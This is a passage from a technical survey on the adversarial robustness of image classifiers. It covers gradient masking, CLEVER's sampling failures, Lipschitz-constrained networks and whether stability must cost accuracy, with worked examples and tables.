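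Suppose a two-class classifier has one input x and the score tanh(50(x − 0.1)), where a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. At x = 0.2 the score is 0.9999 and its slope is 0.0091. Dividing the score by the slope gives an estimated distance to the boundary of about 110, but the score changes sign at x = 0.1, so the true distance is 0.1.

The steepest slope anywhere is 50, and dividing by it gives a valid certified radius of 0.02. Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate gives a larger radius of 0.07. The slope within 0.07 of the input never exceeds 9.0, which would allow a radius of 0.11, but the certificate is capped at 0.07 because the slope bound applies only within that distance. Neither slope can be determined from the gradient at x = 0.2 alone.

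The small gradient would not stop every attack. The gradient's sign still points towards the boundary, so one FGSM step of slightly more than 0.1 would change the prediction. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would stall, because with a step size of 0.1 its first step would cover only 0.0009.

The margin and the loss can be just as misleading. Suppose a logistic classifier has the score 20 · tanh(5t/r), where t is the signed distance from the boundary. At t = r the score is about 20 and the loss about 2 × 10⁻⁹, however small r is. The boundary can therefore be arbitrarily close to an input that the classifier gets right with near certainty. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that, for any number of classes, a very large margin and a very small loss at one input do not limit how unstable the classifier is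 around it.

### Confidence flattens the loss

Scaling up the logits shrinks the loss gradient without moving the boundary, as the earlier logistic example showed. The table shows how scaling affects the local measures, and the distances estimated from them, for a logistic classifier whose score equals its single input. The input is x = 2 and the boundary is at x = 0. The "gap" is log 2, the loss at the boundary, minus the loss at x.

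| Score multiplied by | Loss gradient | Fisher value | Gap divided by gradient | Gap divided by Lipschitz constant of the loss | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 34 million | 0.07 | 2 |

With a factor of 10, the distance estimated from the loss gradient is about 17 million times too large. The distance certified using the Lipschitz constant is still valid but smaller, because the loss is now ten times steeper on the wrong side of the boundary.

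Finlay and Oberman use this certificate to explain one form of gradient masking. Shrinking the gradient does not help if the gap also closes or the loss becomes steeper elsewhere. They also say that the certificate approaches zero whether a defender raises or lowers the softmax temperature (the number that divides the logits), but the table supports this only for lower temperatures. Raising the temperature tenfold, as in the first row, shrinks both the gap and the Lipschitz constant, and the certificate grows to 0.95.

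Rounding can turn a tiny gradient into zero. The gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. A program that stores p as a 32-bit number rounds it to exactly 1 once the score exceeds about 16.6, so the computed gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a practical case in classifiers for voting data. The trained networks often output probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, and an attack on two of the architectures received zero gradients. On a third, attack success did not rise steadily with the allowed radius. The paper traces the problem to floating-point arithmetic and overcomes it by modifying AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio loss. The modification was needed because the standard loss compares the highest logit with the third-highest,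 and these classifiers have only two classes.

### What CLEVER's samples can miss

If one gradient is not enough, an evaluator can sample many. CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced, estimates a local Lipschitz constant in this way:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball of radius R around the image. At each point, compute the gradient of the predicted class's lead over a rival, and keep the largest gradient norm.
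2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is the only one of the three possible limiting distributions for maxima that has a finite upper end, and that upper end serves as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the lead by the estimate, and cap the result at R.

The method computes 512,000 gradients per image and rival class, which is feasible even for ImageNet networks. The score is meant to estimate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so it should never exceed the length of a perturbation that fools the network. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, however, the ℓ2 score exceeded the length of a perturbation found by the Carlini-Wagner attack for 15–25% of images, depending on the target class. For two other networks this happened for at most 4% of images. The score is not a lower bound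 for these images, though Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small.

Sampling can fail without any deliberate trick, as the tanh score shows. Suppose the score depends on the first of 3,072 coordinates, and the samples come from an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. A random displacement spreads its length over all coordinates, so it typically moves the first one by only 0.009, while the steep region around the boundary is 0.1 away. The largest of 512,000 sampled slopes would be about 0.6, compared with a true maximum of 50, and the estimated distance to the boundary would be capped at 0.5, five times the true distance. The statistical fit can raise the slope estimate, but only a roughly 17-fold increase would bring the estimated distance down to 0.1. With the radius of 5 that Weng and colleagues used, the samples would reach the steep region.

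Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a harder case. He puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network, which rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels per unit of brightness:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255

Rounding the input hardly changes the image or the predictions. But the rounding function is a staircase, flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random sample is almost surely zero, and CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant.

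CLEVER is only meant for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase is not one, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If there is one input and a ramp takes up a fraction δ of each step, the chance that N samples all miss the ramps is (1 − δ)^N, which is 99.5% for N = 512,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Such a ramp is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ wide, while neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.2 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so most ramps would contain no number that the computer could sample.

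His more general objection is that every function on a computer changes in discrete jumps, so no program strictly meets CLEVER's assumptions. Saturated units inside a network can have the same effect as the staircase. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that CLEVER avoids saturated softmax outputs by using logits, and that random sampling is likely to escape small regions with masked gradients. For staircases created by a rounding step, they run the network normally but compute the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged. They consider this legitimate because CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know what their network contains.

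The reply reports tests of the approach on an ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with each colour channel reduced from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither transformation inflated the score, so the reply answers the staircase example for a user who recognises the staircase. It does not answer the objection about silent failures. Using logits avoids saturation only in the final softmax, and hidden units can still saturate.

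### Defences that hid their gradients

Gradient masking has misled researchers on a larger scale. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, all claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were unusable by design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the threat models the original papers had chosen.

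The gradients failed for three reasons. Some defences contained steps without a useful derivative, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so the gradient for one random draw was a poor guide to the gradient for the next. A third group passed the image through a long chain of computations that made gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues used smooth approximations for the first problem, averaged over the randomness for the second and changed variables for the third. None of these remedies requires an unusually powerful attacker.

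Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, shows how much masking can hide. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding. The original evaluation had already given reason to doubt the 80%, because adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

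Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed robustness, and Mądry and colleagues had already run all the tests for masking that Athalye's group recommends.

### Flat loss landscapes without robustness

Like a small gradient, a flat loss is not necessarily a sign of robustness. Researchers measure several kinds of flatness, and some are only weakly related to whether a prediction changes.

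Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measured how sharply the loss curves with respect to the weights of one layer during an attack. The loss became sharper until the label changed, then flat again as the attack continued. The logistic classifier behaves the same way, because the curvature of its loss contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.018 at a score of 4, 0.25 at the boundary and 0.018 again at a score of −4. The loss therefore curves as little at a confidently wrong prediction as at an equally confident right one.

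The follow-up paper, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026), formalises the idea. It proves that flatness in the penultimate layer implies local but not global robustness, and finds that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

Other evidence favours flatness. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that adversarially trained networks were more robust on new images if their loss changed less when the weights changed. The two findings are compatible because Stutz and colleagues measured the loss on adversarial examples, so their measure already includes an attack, unlike flatness on clean images.

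Flattening a loss landscape directly has also left robustness almost unchanged. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) flattened the landscape of the loss that measures changes in a network's maps of influential pixels. They added a term to adversarial training that made the maps more stable under random noise, or less stable when they reversed its sign. A small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD attack was 35.25% with the flatter landscape, 34.86% with the sharper one and 35.11% without the added term.

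Chen and colleagues accept that adversarially trained networks have a flatter classification loss, and this experiment does not show that such flatness is useless. But their maps multiply each pixel by its gradient, so the extra term also discouraged changes in the gradient under random noise. This did not help, which is consistent with the earlier observation that random directions are a poor guide to the worst one.

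Their figures for Fashion-MNIST are harder to trust, because the small network with the flatter landscape classified 86.81% of attacked images correctly but only 69.88% of clean ones. A working attack cannot raise accuracy, since it could always leave an image unchanged.

### Removing the scale and bounding the curvature

The effect of confidence is the easiest of these problems to correct. Dividing the logit margin by its slope gives 2 in every row of the logistic table, because scaling the logits multiplies both by the same factor. CLEVER uses this ratio, and AutoAttack uses a ratio of logit differences to remove the effect of scale from attacks. But a scale-free measure can still be local, so it doesn't correct the tanh example, where the score is already a logit and the ratio of 110 is just as wrong as before.

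A bound on curvature limits how quickly the slope can change. Weng and colleagues proved a certificate of this kind in their reply. Let γ be the lead over a rival class, b the gradient norm of the lead at the image, and a the largest curvature of the lead within a ball of radius R. For ℓ2 perturbations, the prediction cannot change to that rival within a distance of

min { R, (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a }

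For the tanh score, b is 0.0091, γ is 1 and the curvature is at most 1,925, which gives a certified radius of 0.032. This radius is valid and larger than the 0.02 from the global Lipschitz constant, so the gradient at the image is useful when combined with a proven curvature bound.

The theorem requires a twice-differentiable network, which excludes ReLU. Weng and colleagues also estimate *a* from samples, so their second-order score can miss steep places just as the first-order one can. On a CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, the second-order score averaged 0.036, the first-order score 0.049 and the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack 0.264. Curvature penalties such as CURE discourage the bending that makes a gradient misleading, but they do not give the proven bound either.

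### How well do local measures predict attacks?

Local measures can rank networks even if they poorly estimate the distance to an adversarial example. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested a theoretical bound on the extra loss that attacks cause, using networks that separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The bound was about ten times too large, but it rose and fell with the actual extra loss. The networks' average sensitivity to sampled perturbations also rose with their largest sampled sensitivity.

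Xu and Sivaranjani compared a network trained in the ordinary way with one trained for robustness. They report that their local Lipschitz bounds matched the pattern of failures under PGD. These bounds avoid the sampling problem, but two networks are too few to show how well such bounds predict attacks in general.

Both studies used PGD or similar attacks as the reference and were limited to small tasks or small networks. The Fisher scores in the previous section did less well across architectures, and Zhang, Li and colleagues present them as a complement to attacks.

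### Checks before believing a robustness claim

Gradient-regularised models need especially careful tests because their training reduces the very quantity that many attacks follow. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
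- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not reach 100% success.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more points in the ball, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger radius does not bring a much higher success rate.

Each sign shows that the attack could be better. The absence of these signs does not prove robustness, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring the degree of masking rather than just its presence, so that researchers could compare networks without designing a new attack for each one.

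Recent papers apply these checks with varying rigour. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was weaker against the paper's defence than each of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks, as expected if the defence doesn't mask gradients.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from changes in the loss along random directions. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except the Laplace RFC, which the paper therefore describes as having masked gradients. But for most models, SPSA estimated each gradient from only 16 samples, although the images have hundreds of pixels. A gradient-free attack this weak can reveal masking by beating PGD, but its failure to do so is little evidence that a model's gradients aren't masked.

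Another check compares the computed gradient with slopes measured directly from the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) did this along ten random directions per image, with steps from 0.0001 to 0.01. The mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the gradients were neither vanishing nor exploding. This makes a broken gradient computation unlikely, but it cannot rule out a steep region further away. For the tanh score at x = 0.2, a step of 0.01 to either side gives a slope of 0.0107. That is within 0.0016 of the gradient, so it would pass the same comparison, even though the boundary is only ten steps away. Evaluators should therefore also test steps as large as the threat model's radius.

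Transfer attacks need a suitable source network. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that the gradients of robust ImageNet models resemble those of other robust models more than those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network are therefore a weak test of a gradient-regularised one. Even with a robust source, the best transfer attack succeeded on only 12.5% of images against the strongest defence, so transfer attacks cannot replace direct ones.

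For a gradient-regularised model, the direct attacks should include one on the logit margin, since training may have flattened the cross-entropy loss without moving the boundary. Evaluators should also combine attacks as AutoAttack does, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each break 40% of the images but never the same ones, either alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but the true figure is at most 20%.

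Finlay and Oberman came close to this standard. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the gradient-free Boundary attack and LogBarrier, which does not depend on local gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, which is evidence against widespread masking. For a significant share, another attack found a smaller one, so PGD alone would have overstated the networks' robustness. Finlay and Oberman conclude that gradient regularisation does not cause masking, but their tests support this only for the networks they trained, and the tests preceded AutoAttack.

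## Must a more stable classifier be less accurate?

Classifiers trained for stability usually make more errors on unaltered images. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network, compared with 76.9% for the Lipschitz-constrained network that had the highest certified robust accuracy in the same comparison.

This loss of accuracy has four possible causes. A classifier that is both accurate and stable may not exist. If one does exist, networks may be unable to represent it, training may fail to find it, or there may be too little data to learn it from. The first cause is unlikely for standard image datasets at the usual perturbation radii, but there is evidence for each of the other three.

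### A stable classifier for separated classes

Suppose every image in class A is at least 2r away from every image in class B, in whatever norm the threat model uses. Write dist(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest image in A, and let the score

f(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / 2

decide the class, with positive scores meaning A. This classifier is both accurate and stable on the given images:

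1. By the triangle inequality, moving x by δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖. Half of their difference therefore also changes by at most ‖δ‖, so f is 1-Lipschitz.
2. An image in A has dist(x, A) = 0 and dist(x, B) ≥ 2r, so its score is at least r. By the same argument, an image in B has a score of at most −r.
3. The absolute value of a single 1-Lipschitz score is a certified radius, so every image has a certified radius of at least r.

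With more than two classes, the negative distance to each class can serve as its logit, and the 2L formula again gives r.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, used a rescaled version of this score and measured how far apart the classes are in real datasets. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. From both datasets, Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

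| Data | Between training images | Between test and training images | Attack radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All these distances exceed 2ε, so the construction certifies every remaining training image at the attack radius. For CIFAR-10 it certifies a radius of 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. Huster, Chiang and Chadha found in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in the ℓ2 norm. That allows a certified radius of 2.29, about 16 times the common test radius of 36/255.

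However, the construction memorises the dataset. A new photograph of a dog may be closer in pixel distance to a stored cat than to any stored dog, and the function would then misclassify it as a cat. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the function would probably generalise poorly.

### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and robustness can conflict regardless of the training algorithm. In their example, each input has one reliable feature and many weak ones. Suppose the reliable feature equals the label, 1 or −1, in 95% of cases and its opposite in the rest. Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 for class 1 and −0.03 for class −1, with independent noise of standard deviation 1.

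A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift the weak features' averages to those of the opposite class, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No other classifier can combine high accuracy with robustness on this problem. Consider inputs whose reliable feature indicates class 1 and whose weak features come from class −1. Without an attack, these are the 5% of class −1 inputs with a flipped reliable feature. If the two classes have equal error rates, a classifier with an overall error of 1% can assign at most a fifth of these inputs to class 1. Under attack, 95% of class 1 inputs look exactly the same as these, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of that 95% right. Its robust accuracy is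 therefore at most 19%.

Yang and colleagues reply that the two classes in this example are not separated, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and Gaussian noise is unbounded. The result also requires an attack radius at least as large as the distance between the two averages, but attack radii for images are far smaller than the measured separations. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

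This conclusion assumes, as Yang and colleagues state, that the samples represent the underlying distributions. Separation in a sample is weak evidence that they do. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from the example above, the closest two with different labels would be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞, because two inputs almost always differ widely in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features. That is over 60 times the attack radius, so this dataset would easily pass the separation test even though its trade-off is unavoidable. The distance-based score would certify every sampled input but make errors on new ones.

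Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and stable classifier exists for images. People still recognise photographs altered within the usual radii, so these changes do not remove the information needed to classify the photographs.

### What layer-by-layer bounds can represent

A network certified with the product of its layers' norms needs that product to be small, as well as its true Lipschitz constant. For ReLU networks, the product can be much larger than the true constant, as in the earlier example of the absolute value function. Huster and colleagues proved that this is a general limitation for ℓ∞ norms and not just the result of poorly chosen weights.

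Their proof follows a network's output along a straight line through the input space. It adds up all the changes in slope and the absolute slopes at the two ends. This total is 2 for a function with constant slope 1. For |x| it is 4, because the slope changes by 2 and each end contributes 1. Applying ReLU never increases the total, and a weighted sum multiplies it by at most the sum of the absolute weights. If the product of the layers' norms is k, the total is therefore at most 2k, so no ReLU network can represent |x| with a product below 2.

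A classifier's certificates therefore shrink as the labels alternate more often. Suppose ten training points lie on a line at intervals of 2r, with alternating labels. The distance-based score zigzags between r and −r and certifies a radius of r at every training point. Its total is 18, so any ReLU network that represents it has a product of at least 9. No other ReLU network does better, because lowering the peaks reduces the margin and the product by the same factor. The smallest certified radius from a ReLU network's product is therefore at most r/9.

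Huster and colleagues extend the limit to ℓ2 by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is false for a column of two ones, whose spectral norm is √2 and whose ℓ∞ norm is 1. A separate 2019 theorem by Cem Anil and colleagues covers ℓ2. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), describe it as showing that a 1-Lipschitz network with a monotonic activation such as ReLU cannot exactly represent a non-linear function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The activation must have a slope below 1 somewhere, which shrinks the gradient.

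Anil and colleagues' solution was GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. MinMax is GroupSort with groups of two. A MinMax network can compute |x| with a product of 1. Its first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2.

GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) notes that this theorem constrains the weights after the first layer with ℓ∞ norms. Practical networks mostly use orthogonal matrices instead, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

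ReLU is also sufficient if the layers are arranged differently. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study networks built from the 1-Lipschitz residual layer introduced earlier, x − (2/‖P‖₂²) Pᵀ ReLU(Px + b), and allow smaller non-negative factors in place of 2/‖P‖₂². With the full factor, b = 0 and P = (−1, 1)/√2, this layer turns the pair (x₁, x₂) into (max, min), as MinMax does. Any piecewise linear function with a single output is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. Murari and colleagues use this to show that their networks can represent every such 1-Lipschitz function exactly, and can therefore approximate all other 1-Lipschitz functions.

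Their first theorem leaves the network's first layer unconstrained, so a network built this way is not automatically 1-Lipschitz. A second theorem fixes this with a new architecture that has constrained linear maps between the residual layers. This architecture needs a width of only d + 3, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10, but the theorem sets no limit on its depth. Neither theorem provides a 1-Lipschitz network with several outputs, which a classifier with ten logits would need.

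### Why ℓ∞ stability needs more than small weights

The restriction is much more severe for ℓ∞ perturbations. Zhang and colleagues studied inputs with d coordinates, each 0 or 1. Any two different inputs are 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the distance-based score certifies a radius of 1/2 for any labelling. They compared this with standard 1-Lipschitz networks, in which each layer has an ℓ∞ norm of at most 1 and applies an activation to each value separately. They proved that for every non-constant labelling rule that depends only on the number of ones, some dataset limits these networks to a radius of 1/(2d).

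Logical OR gives a simple proof. Take the all-zeros input with label 0 and the d inputs containing a single one with label 1.

1. Switching on coordinate i changes a first-layer unit by at most the absolute value of its weight for that coordinate. These absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the changes caused by the d possible switches also add up to at most 1.
2. The activation cannot enlarge any of these changes. The next layer takes weighted sums whose absolute weights again add up to at most 1, so the same limit holds for every unit in every layer, including the final score.
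3. At least one of the d switches therefore changes the score by at most 1/d. If every input has a margin of at least s, each switch must move the score from −s or below to s or above. So s is at most 1/(2d).

For inputs the size of an MNIST image, the limit is 0.0006 instead of 0.5, and neither more layers nor a different activation can raise it. By contrast, the largest coordinate minus 0.5 is a 1-Lipschitz score that certifies 0.5 for all these inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the fact that weighted sums with small weights cannot compute maximums and other order statistics, such as the second-largest value.

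GroupSort computes order statistics directly if its groups are large enough. MinMax has to build them from pairs, which takes more than log₂ d layers, or at least 11 for an MNIST-sized input. Earlier MinMax networks for ℓ∞ had at most four layers because deeper ones were hard to train. Some Boolean functions need a depth proportional to d.

SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues developed in response, sorts all of a unit's inputs and takes a weighted sum of the sorted values. A full sort is slow, so they choose weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. For non-negative values, this weighted sum equals the average result of dropping each value with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest. With ρ = 0.5 and the values 5, 3 and 1, both give 3.375. Training can therefore drop values at random and take the maximum instead of sorting. SortNet's certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was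 40.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so removing this limit helped but was not enough for high accuracy.

### The loss sets the balance

Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constraint alone does not reduce accuracy. Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz, and this rescaling does not change its accuracy or robustness. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which shows that such networks can fit very complicated decision boundaries.

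With ordinary cross-entropy, an unconstrained network can always lower its loss on correctly classified images by scaling up its logits. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a network's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as the training loss approaches zero. In one MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its logits, but it can lower its loss further by enlarging the margins of most images while reducing those of a few.

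Suppose images lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Class A has 90% of its images at position 0 and 10% at position 2, while class B has 90% at position 3 and 10% at position 1. The table compares two 1-Lipschitz scores when the loss multiplies the score by 1 or by 10. The straight score is 1.5 − x at position x. The zigzag score is 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 at the four positions.

| Score | Accuracy | Certified at 0.4 | Certified at 1 | Loss, factor 1 | Loss, factor 10 |
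|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Zigzag | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.47 | 0.007 |

The loss is lower for the less accurate score when the factor is 1, and for the accurate one when the factor is 10. At a radius of 0.4, the zigzag score is both more accurate and more stable, so the drop in accuracy is avoidable. At a radius of 1, which is more than half the distance between the classes, the trade-off is unavoidable, because any classifier that is stable within distance 1 of the two large groups must misclassify the two small ones.

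Béthune and colleagues call this factor the temperature, but it is the inverse of Prach and Lampert's T, which divides the logits. As the factor approaches zero, training maximises the average margin, counting the margins of misclassified images as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be barely better than chance even when the classes do not overlap. With a suitable factor, their small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. *LipSSD* (2026) applies the same factor to the classification part of an object detector's loss.

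Chiron and colleagues report more recent measurements on CIFAR-10. They fix the network's Lipschitz constant at L, which has the same effect on the loss as multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's logits by L. Both radii in the table are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| L | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
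| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved all three figures, so the default of L = 1 lost accuracy without gaining robustness. Above L = 4, clean accuracy rose while the other two figures fell. But the certified figures exaggerate the loss of stability. At L = 128, almost no image had a certificate at 36/255, yet about a third withstood AutoAttack at a radius 3.5 times larger.

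Chiron and colleagues propose choosing L so that the network's confidence matches how often it is right. On CIFAR-10 this gave L ≈ 35, with 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified robust accuracy. They acknowledge that this compromise does not maximise certified robustness. Adding an offset to the loss to require larger margins lowered clean accuracy to 76.9% and raised certified robust accuracy to 63.1%.

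### How much size and data stability takes

Fitting data smoothly can also require a larger network than fitting it at all. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a result of this kind in 2021, which they call a universal law of robustness. For n training examples with d coordinates each and a model with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors, if several assumptions hold:

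- The labels contain some noise, and the model's squared error on the training set is below the noise level, so it has partly memorised the noise.
- The inputs come from a mixture of distributions on which every Lipschitz function stays close to its average with high probability, as on a high-dimensional sphere.
- The parameters have bounded size, and small changes in them cause limited changes in the output.

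CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so nd is about 154 million. If images are scaled to a length of about 1, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 12 for a model with one million parameters and 1 for a model with 154 million. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million images of 224 × 224 pixels, nd is about 190 billion, almost a hundred times the two billion parameters of the LipNeXt model.

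These figures are only orders of magnitude. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, which would lower the required size, and the formula omits constants. The law doesn't apply to a model that does not fit the label noise. Where it does apply, a large enough p makes a smooth fit possible but does not ensure that training finds one or that the fit is accurate on new images.

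Results on new images suggest that data is a major limit on robustness. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially and found that 93.5% of training images withstood a ten-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, compared with 43.5% of test images. The network could therefore represent a classifier that was robust on the training set, and training could find it, but more than half of that robustness did not carry over to new images.

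They also estimated local Lipschitz constants by searching the ball around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change. The average was 426 for ordinary training, 26 for adversarial training and 13 for the strongest version of TRADES, which had the highest robust accuracy of the three at 48.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that locally smoother networks are mostly more robust. But a network trained with a gradient penalty averaged 29, close to the 26 for adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was only 21.3%. The average constant cannot determine robust accuracy by itself, because robust accuracy also depends on the margins.

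Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap in accuracy between training and test images. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. Both improved, so the network without dropout had not reached the limit of any unavoidable trade-off. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

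In 2018, Huster and colleagues found similar certificates on training and validation data, which suggested that early Lipschitz-constrained networks had the opposite problem and were too restricted to fit even the training data. Béthune and colleagues later trained 1-Lipschitz networks on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10. With a small loss factor, training and validation accuracy converged with relatively few images, but at a low level. With larger factors, the networks needed more images to close the gap.

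Béthune and colleagues also prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin can learn from a finite number of examples, whatever the network's size. For images, this number is far too large to be useful. There are 2³⁰⁷² CIFAR-sized images whose values are all 0 or 1, and any two of them are at least 1 apart in ℓ2. A 1-Lipschitz score can therefore give them any labels with a margin of 0.5, so the constraint alone barely narrows the choice of classifier. Learning from 50,000 images is possible only because real photographs are much less varied.

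When Chiron and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images, certified robust accuracy at 36/255 fell from 37.6% to 25.8%. But their method also raised L from 15.7 to 34.7, so the drop does not show that more data reduces robustness.

In 2025, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set increased certified robust accuracy by about 5%. They also constructed a problem in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponentially large amount of data. So even when a stable classifier exists, a realistic dataset may not be enough to find it.

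Generated images are one way to get more data. As described earlier, LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 and BRONet on ImageNet had higher certified robust accuracy when trained with them, although the LipNeXt network trained this way also had twice as many parameters.

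## How do these methods compare with adversarial training?

Adversarial training usually gives the highest accuracy under attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction for a new input is robust. Gradient penalties don't guarantee this either, although on ImageNet one came within five percentage points of adversarial training with less computation. Lipschitz-bounded networks do provide such guarantees, but mostly for ℓ2 perturbations, whereas most results for adversarial training concern ℓ∞.

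### Gradient penalties before 2024

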